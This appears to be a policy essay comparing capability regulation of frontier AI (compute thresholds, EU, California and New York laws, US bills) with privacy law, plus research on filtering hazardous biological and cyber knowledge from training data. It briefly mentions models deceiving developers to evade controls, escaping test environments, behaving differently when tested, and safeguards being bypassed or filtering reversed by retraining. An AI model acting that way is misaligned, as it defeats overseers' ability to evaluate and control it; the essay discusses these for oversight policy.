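Courts deal with many harms by awarding damages, which also gives companies a reason to be careful. Damages work less well for very large harms. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Damages also can't stop an engineered virus that is already spreading. Supporters of regulating model capabilities therefore want a rule that applies before a model is released.

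Such a rule is feasible because it would apply to few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs, and a regulator could send inspectors to all of them. Privacy regulators have to supervise far more organisations.

The argument doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. It also justifies rules only for models that give an attacker much more help than a search engine or an older model would, and it gets weaker if the number of capable developers grows.

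### How a capability rule works

Legislators writing a capability rule must first decide whom it covers. Nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and testing every model would be expensive, so legislators use criteria they can measure earlier, such as training compute, revenue or research spending.

The developer or an outside tester then evaluates the models that the rule covers. To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, testers might give 40 volunteers with no training in biology a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half can use the model, and the other half can use only a search engine. If 12 of the 20 with the model succeed and 5 of the 20 without it, the success rates are 60% and 25%. The measured gain is 35 percentage points, but with groups this small the true gain could be anywhere from about 6 to 64 points. Cyber evaluations are easier to repeat,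 because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice server worked.

The results determine which safeguards the model needs. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second model that blocks suspicious questions and answers, or offer the full version only to customers it has checked. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, since a thief could remove the refusals. Some safeguards involve monitoring users, which can conflict with privacy rules.

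After release, the developer must report serious incidents, but the definition of an incident varies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York generally count an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, while a federal draft from June 2026 did not require this. The state laws make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, which counts even if no one is harmed. Under these laws, a model's escape from a test environment might go unreported if it involved no deception or injury, although a regulator would learn a lot from it.

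Finally, the government may be able to keep a model off the market. An approval rule requires the developer to get an official's agreement before releasing the model, while a halt rule lets the developer release it unless an official steps in. The difference matters most when the test results are unclear, because an approval rule then delays release, while a halt rule allows it.

### Compute thresholds

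Most of these laws and bills begin with training compute. Engineers write the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token as

C = 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six.

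A dense model is one that uses all its parameters for every token. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text,

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was about this size. Training such a model takes well over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but only about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

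Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token would need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds despite being more than twice as large as the dense model.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count toward the threshold. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) as well as the original training run. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by moving some of the training to a later stage.

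### The laws in the EU, California and New York

California considered a stricter bill before it adopted its present law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 1047, the 2024 bill that EFF opposed, would have required developers to assess risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits before release. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

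California's next law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have prohibited some releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which applies from January 2027, largely follows California's law.

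| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights, society or the EU market | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Much the same as California |
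| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model and report incidents | Much the same as California |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

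The EU has the broadest definition of the risk. Developers can show compliance through an industry code of practice, which lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. In California, a catastrophe counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision.

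The American definition is narrower still because the harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped 100 criminals kill one person each, the deaths would total twice the threshold, but no single incident would reach it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June federal draft left this requirement out.

The laws also differ in how much they leave to the developer. In California, a large developer decides which risks would make it hold back a model, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own published rules. It is therefore harder to show that a company has broken its rules if they are vague. The EU sets the duties itself, and the European Commission can test a model and, if necessary, make the provider restrict or withdraw it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for each violation in California.

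CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. This is true, but publishing a framework is the least demanding part of capability regulation. Neither the two state laws nor the AI Act requires a developer to obtain permission before releasing a model.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appeared to have fined a developer under these rules. This is unsurprising because the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August, and SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year.

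The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework required further safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written, a predictable problem when a law lets companies set the standard.

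The most forceful action against a model did not depend on any AI law. In June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new Anthropic models, within days of their release. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the restrictions forced a shutdown of the models, and that officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

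A government can therefore stop a frontier model in days, whereas the Irish inquiry into Google's location data took more than six years. But the department had to use an export law, which Lieu's office calls awkward. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act to make sure a model can be shut down if it goes rogue or has inadequate safeguards. A law written for the purpose could also specify what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal. Such rules matter because the same administration punished Anthropic over a contract earlier in the year.

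### What the White House asks of developers

In September President Trump signed an accord on what he now calls "super intelligence" with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should also check it, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

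The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. But in October, his AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. By then they will also announce how they will introduce controls, including ones that keep models out of systems they should not enter. They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors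 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The government also tests some models itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, on terms similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted in 2024. This lets testers measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide.

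All this is officially voluntary, but companies that remember the June order have a strong reason to cooperate. Trump's approach may therefore work fairly well in the short run. Its weaknesses are that it depends on the current officials, who can drop or add demands without asking Congress, and that the public can't check whether a company has kept its promises.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would turn some of these demands into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

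Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (news release, Targeted News Service). It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In September, Schiff had argued for placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which he called one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

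The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three in the newsletter's view. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill would also cover models that a company keeps for its own research. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

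The draft would also let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and require a certain level of human oversight. These powers address the fear that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use them to ban fully automated AI research.

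Such a limit is easier to write than to apply. Suppose CAISI said that a new model may complete tasks at most twice as long as its predecessor could. The company would learn whether it had exceeded the limit only after training the model, and the result would depend on which tasks the testers chose. A limit on inputs, such as the computation available for automated research, would be easier to check in advance, but inputs are a less accurate measure of capability. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track these trends. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

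Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four other members from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The original covered models above 10²⁶ operations and placed heavier duties on developers that had spent more on AI over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed and treats self-improving AI as a separate category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

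Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the proposal would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the proposal could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. That seems right if the test would replace powers like the one Commerce used in June. Anthropic could fairly answer that the June order shows why companies want a clear legal test.

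None of the three bills will become law soon. In September, Senator Mark Warner told reporters that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Democrats have since won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which improves the bills' chances. But the new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

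### More efficient training

Compute thresholds have become less useful as developers have learned to train better models with fewer operations. Under California's law, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

The problem gets worse every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable.

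The EU partly addresses this problem. Its threshold is ten times lower than California's, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are comparable. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. Compute is therefore a first filter, and difficult cases depend on capability. FRONTIER's spending tiers also address the problem, because a company that spends billions on research is likely to have capable models even if no single training run is very large.

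These replies support having a threshold, but not California's current one. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting in January 2027. Until legislators act on those recommendations, a leading model could fall outside the law's definition if its developer trained it efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

### Open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither a halt order nor a privacy regulator's deletion order can reach the copies that others hold. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little more.

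Supporters of capability rules reply that this is a reason to test such models before release. An approval rule fits open models better than a halt rule does, since developers can't recall weights once they are released. But it would place a heavier burden on open developers, whose models let small companies and researchers work without depending on a few large suppliers. Regulators could limit that burden by blocking the release of weights only when tests find a severe danger that the public doesn't already face from other models.

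Foreign developers are harder to regulate. An American licensing rule can't stop a company in China from publishing weights, although CAISI can test them, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If foreign models are a few months behind the American frontier, domestic rules delay access to new capabilities by a few months. Defenders could use that time to fix the software flaws that the newest models find. The delay would help much less in preparing for a new virus, since developing vaccines and adding hospital capacity usually take longer.

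### What evaluations miss

A test can easily understate what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a difficult cyberattack. If testers let it try 20 times, it has an 82% chance of failing every time. An attacker who lets it try 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also build better tools around the model after release. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

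Developers can run more attempts, give testers versions without safeguards and repeat the tests when better tools appear. Outside testers help because a company benefits financially from a reassuring result, and the bypasses that officials reportedly found in June suggest that outsiders can find what a developer has missed. A passed test should count only as limited evidence of safety. A rule that certifies a model as safe because it passed could leave people worse off if customers then become less careful.

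The quality of testing also depends on the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposed federal plan, writes that a release requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI has too few staff, it must delay models for months or approve them without properly examining them. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This favours the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators over the verification organisations in the other two bills, provided Congress pays for them.

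### Who benefits from the rules

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, and some of them have asked for regulation. Critics suspect that they want to keep competitors out. NetChoice, an industry group, objected to the June federal draft, saying its audit and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) quotes NetChoice as well as safety groups that favour the audits.

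The present thresholds spare most small companies. If a company spends $1 billion on a training run, $10 million for evaluations and audits adds 1% to the cost. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has almost no duties under SB 53, because it has not trained a frontier model. A licensing system would be more likely to hurt small companies, because established companies can lobby the agency and new competitors have to wait for approval. Small companies could also suffer if legislators lowered the compute threshold to keep up with more efficient training, since smaller developers would then have to pay for the same audits.

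EFF fears that officials will abuse such powers, and large companies could be targets too. Officials angry with a developer could delay its licence and call the delay a safety measure. Congress could reduce this danger with published criteria, deadlines and quick appeals to a court. But these protections also slow down emergency orders. The SAFE AI Act's combination of ordinary procedures and a narrow emergency power therefore makes sense if courts can review the emergency orders soon afterwards.

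### Regulating use and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the case for controlling models. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that nobody can tell whether an output is harmful without knowing the context. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary marketing email, because the harm comes from the link or the deception behind it. A model that refused to write anything a fraudster might use would be nearly useless. They think email filters and browsers are better places to stop the attack.

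*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that limiting who can have capable models gets harder as training gets cheaper, and that such limits concentrate power in a few companies. It favors resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks whatever tools the attackers have, for example through faster software updates, better fraud detection and stronger public institutions. Guariglia made similar proposals to Congress on cybersecurity.

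This is the best objection to capability rules for common harms such as phishing, where an attacker needs little skill and defenders get many chances to learn. It also fits cybersecurity fairly well, since a model that finds software flaws can help the people who repair them. The objection is weaker where one successful attack could kill thousands of people. Defenders can't learn from a series of small engineered pandemics, and better defences may take years to build. The phishing example also doesn't fully apply here, because detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus more contagious have few innocent uses outside a small number of laboratories.

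Regulating capabilities and building resilience overlap in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, and SB 53 requires little else. They mainly object to approval rules such as those in the MONITOR Act. Resilience also depends on knowing what new models can do. A hospital can update its systems before a model that finds flaws in them is widely available only if someone has tested the model and warned the hospital in time.

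## Whether limits on personal data limit dangerous capabilities

Privacy law could still limit dangerous capabilities indirectly, by keeping models from training on the data they need to develop those capabilities. This would most strengthen the case for replacing capability regulation with privacy law when the threat is cyberattacks or engineered viruses, because these can do harm without involving anyone's personal data. But the approach would work only if models learned the relevant skills largely from information about people.

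### Where the skills come from

Most of a language model's training text comes from web pages. *A Little Leak Will Sink a Great Ship* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2024) lists the training data sources that developers disclosed for six models. The data for OLMo, an open model, was about 84% web pages, 13% code from GitHub (a site where programmers share their work) and 3% scientific papers.

Models learn to code from existing code, manuals and programmers' forums. Code files often include their authors' names and email addresses, which are personal data, but the instructions to the computer usually aren't about anyone. A developer can delete the names and the program will still run. Skill in cyberattacks builds on coding skill and public descriptions of software flaws. These descriptions may name the person who found the flaw, but an attacker doesn't need the name to exploit it.

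Knowledge of biology comes from textbooks, scientific papers, and databases of genes and proteins. Papers contain some personal data, such as the names of their authors and the researchers they cite. Some biological data, such as patients' genomes, are highly personal and matter a great deal for medicine. But the genome of a virus is not personal data, and neither is a measurement of how well a mutated virus infects cells.

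Developers also train models on synthetic data. Microsoft's phi-1, a small coding model from 2023, was trained on about 6 billion tokens of selected web text and code and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by another model. It solved about half the problems on a standard programming test. An exercise about sorting a list needs no personal data, though the model that writes it may have been trained on some.

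Models gain further skill through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that gives the right output or breaking into a practice server. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The tasks need no personal data, but the method adds to earlier training on ordinary web text and doesn't replace it.

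Users' conversations and coding sessions may matter more to a model's capabilities than other personal data, because they show developers what people ask for and where models fail. Developers publish little about how much these records improve their models. If a privacy law made the records unavailable, a company could still pay programmers to produce similar ones and consent to their use.

### A moderate privacy law

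Suppose a law prohibited training on private messages, contact details, and medical and financial records. Contact details make up very little of the web. *Dolma* (2024), the text collection used for OLMo, was filtered for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its web pages. The filter masked these details in 0.02% of documents and removed another 0.001% that contained six or more. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) cautions that such searches find only a small part of the personal information in training data, because much of it has no fixed format. The law would therefore remove more than this, including many people's posts about their illnesses.

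Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested a much larger loss of training text. They left out websites that had opted out of crawling by AI companies, which cut the text by 8%, and compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without those sites. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the sites averaged 42.8% and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. Leaving out 1,158 news publishers as well barely changed the average, which was 42.6%, probably because other sites repeat the news.

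These models were too small to provide a sensitive test. On one four-option multiple-choice exam, they all scored about 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Fan and colleagues also found a loss of medical knowledge when they excluded major medical publishers. But the excluded material was published articles, not patients' records, so a moderate privacy law would not cause the same loss. This indirect evidence suggests that such a law could protect many people while barely changing what models can do.

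### A strict opt-in law

Suppose a law required developers to get opt-in consent from every living person named on a page before training on it. Kaneko and Baldwin sampled 5 million documents from each of the six models' training data and looked for people's names and 20 other kinds of detail, such as phone and card numbers. On average, 75.1% of the documents contained at least one of these. For OLMo the figure was 66.7%, even though the Dolma team found contact details in only about 0.02% of its web pages. Most of the difference must come from counting names.

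The higher figures are only a rough guide to what the law would cover. Software that recognises names can't distinguish a living person from Napoleon or Sherlock Holmes, so it flags some pages that the law wouldn't cover. It also misses pages that identify people without naming them.

Consent would be hard to obtain for a page that names several people, because one refusal would exclude it. If 30% of people opted in, independently of each other, only 2.7% of pages naming three people would qualify (0.3³). A scientific paper with three authors that cites 40 other researchers by name would need 43 permissions. Even if 95% of researchers agreed, only about 11% of such papers would qualify.

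The loss of so much text might do less damage than one would expect. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of many training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, L is about 1.82. With only a quarter of the tokens, it rises to about 1.86. The formula assumes that the remaining text is of the same kind as before, which would not be true here. Nearly all scientific papers name their authors, so models would lose far more science than anonymous product descriptions.

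A strict privacy law would therefore limit AI capabilities without being designed to. By removing signed papers from training data, it would weaken models in virology, but also in crop science and cancer research. An anonymous guide to breaking into servers would remain. The law would not require anyone to test whether models had become safer, and a company that obtained enough consent could lawfully train on the most dangerous papers. People who want to slow AI development in general may welcome the law's effects, but for reasons other than privacy.

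Developers would try to keep the papers by deleting the names. A strict law could prohibit this too, because copying a page to remove names counts as processing under the GDPR's broad definition. If legislators allowed it, developers could keep most of the technical text, and the strict law would limit capabilities only slightly more than the moderate one.

Synthetic data would probably fill more of the gap for code than for biology. A developer can generate programs, run them and keep the ones that work, but checking a synthetic paper's claims about how a new virus behaves may require an experiment. Companies that had trained good models before the law would also have an advantage, because they could use those models to write the synthetic text. The EDPB's draft guidelines recommend synthetic data, a substitute that helps developers preserve their models' capabilities.

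### Removing hazardous science

Removing data limits capability much better when developers choose which data to remove by subject. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they measured this with questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

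The researchers had another model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program to avoid removing some harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

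The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, perhaps because they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%. The researchers found no loss of performance in unrelated subjects.

Anyone who downloads an open model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training it further. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Yet Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100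 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text could be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the harmless documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when the researchers supplied its abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that people who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a model that can combine 50 papers and explain them to a novice could add more. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models improve.

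Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove knowledge more precisely by filtering out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

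Hazardous knowledge also seems to depend heavily on particular pieces of text, which makes precise filtering more promising. *Bergson* (2026) describes a test in which removing the most influential tokens from a set of training documents harmed a model's performance on biosecurity questions 21 times as much as removing random ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by removing medical documents and periodically training the model to do worse on some of them. With a model of about one billion parameters, restoring its ability to predict medical text took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but it still amounts to only about 20 books of text. The figure isn't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams measured recovery differently.

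Developers have begun to filter dangerous information out of training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about weapons of mass destruction from the training data of experimental models at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This reduced the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, leaving most of it intact. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Outsiders can't easily judge these filters because companies disclose little about their training data.

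Filtering training data leaves a developer with one version of a model for everyone, including vaccine researchers who need the missing knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that stores what a model learns about virology, cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects in separate modules. A developer can delete the virology module from the public version and keep it for a trusted laboratory. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could break into a computer, and Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models.

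Cyberattack skills may be much harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biological viruses. Repairing a flaw in code takes much the same understanding as exploiting it, and a model can gain more skill by practising on servers even after a developer has filtered its training data. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

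None of these experiments removed personal data. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* looked for words such as "pathogen", so it would have discarded a laboratory manual that named no one and kept a politician's leaked medical file. The experiments support controlling what models learn, but they don't support using privacy law to do it.

### Tiered access to data about pathogens

Models that work directly with genes or proteins raise a similar problem. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. But for viral proteins, the models trained without viral data improved with size only 36% as much as the others, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

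The protection was uneven and easy to undo. Most of the performance loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, with almost none on the influenza family. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for at most about $80. Filtering can also leave related information behind. *ViroBench* (2026) found that a DNA model trained without viral sequences was still competitive at classifying viruses, perhaps because animal genomes contain remnants of old infections. These results matter because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

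The $80 estimate assumes that an attacker already has the missing data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore want to control access to the most dangerous data before anyone can train on them. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
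| BDL-1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outdoors or evade detection | Only for people with verified credentials |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, harmful or resistant to treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
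| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known forms | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. If they train a model on highly hazardous data, its weights may have to stay there too. The idea comes from medical research, where similar systems protect patients' records. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind both private and publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

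The rules would cover only newly created data, because nobody can recall sequences that are already public. Much of what an attacker needs for retraining may therefore remain available. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have to guess which viral data to exclude because there is no expert-backed guidance. An official list would reduce this guesswork even if some of the restricted data leaked.

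The levels also assume that experimental measurements, such as how a mutation affects infection, will matter more than genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this, but it may turn out to be wrong, and they acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If better models can predict the rest from sequences, the rules would have to restrict a lot more ordinary data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, says how broad such controls need to be is an open question.

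Broader controls would do more damage to useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked early in the pandemic. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This answers much of the concern, but scientists may need data on related viruses before officials recognise an outbreak. Congress is more interested in opening up biological data. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to give American researchers streamlined access to it. Wider access is compatible with restrictions if they stay narrow, but a database that helps researchers could also make retraining easier.

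Another option is to control the finished tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting tools by risk and verifying who wants to use them. Such controls could cover a model trained on already public data, but only if its developer hasn't published the weights.

The proposed data levels would restrict measurements of a bat virus but not a database of every citizen's home address. They limit capability by regulating data, but they don't protect anyone's privacy. Some data, such as genetic data from patients, raises both privacy and capability concerns. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access that would guard against both identifying people and reconstructing a pathogen's dangerous traits. A regulator would still have to judge these two risks separately for the same file.

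### Where personal data adds to the danger

Some dangerous abilities depend on personal data, most clearly face search but also impersonation. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of scanned documents used in machine learning and found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of them (4.0%), including 2,342 American Social Security numbers. A document that combines such a number with a name, home address, and date and place of birth supplies most of what identity fraud requires. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found real people's résumés, some with home addresses and nationalities, in a large dataset scraped from the web.

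Deleting these documents would remove a ready source of material for fraud. It would do less to limit a model's ability to imitate people, which the model can learn from other people's data. For example, voice-cloning software can learn from volunteers' recordings and then needs only a short sample of the victim's voice. Privacy law can make that sample harder to obtain, but not if the victim has posted videos online.

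The evidence on targeted persuasion is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that personal details helped much less and that how developers had trained and prompted the models mattered more.

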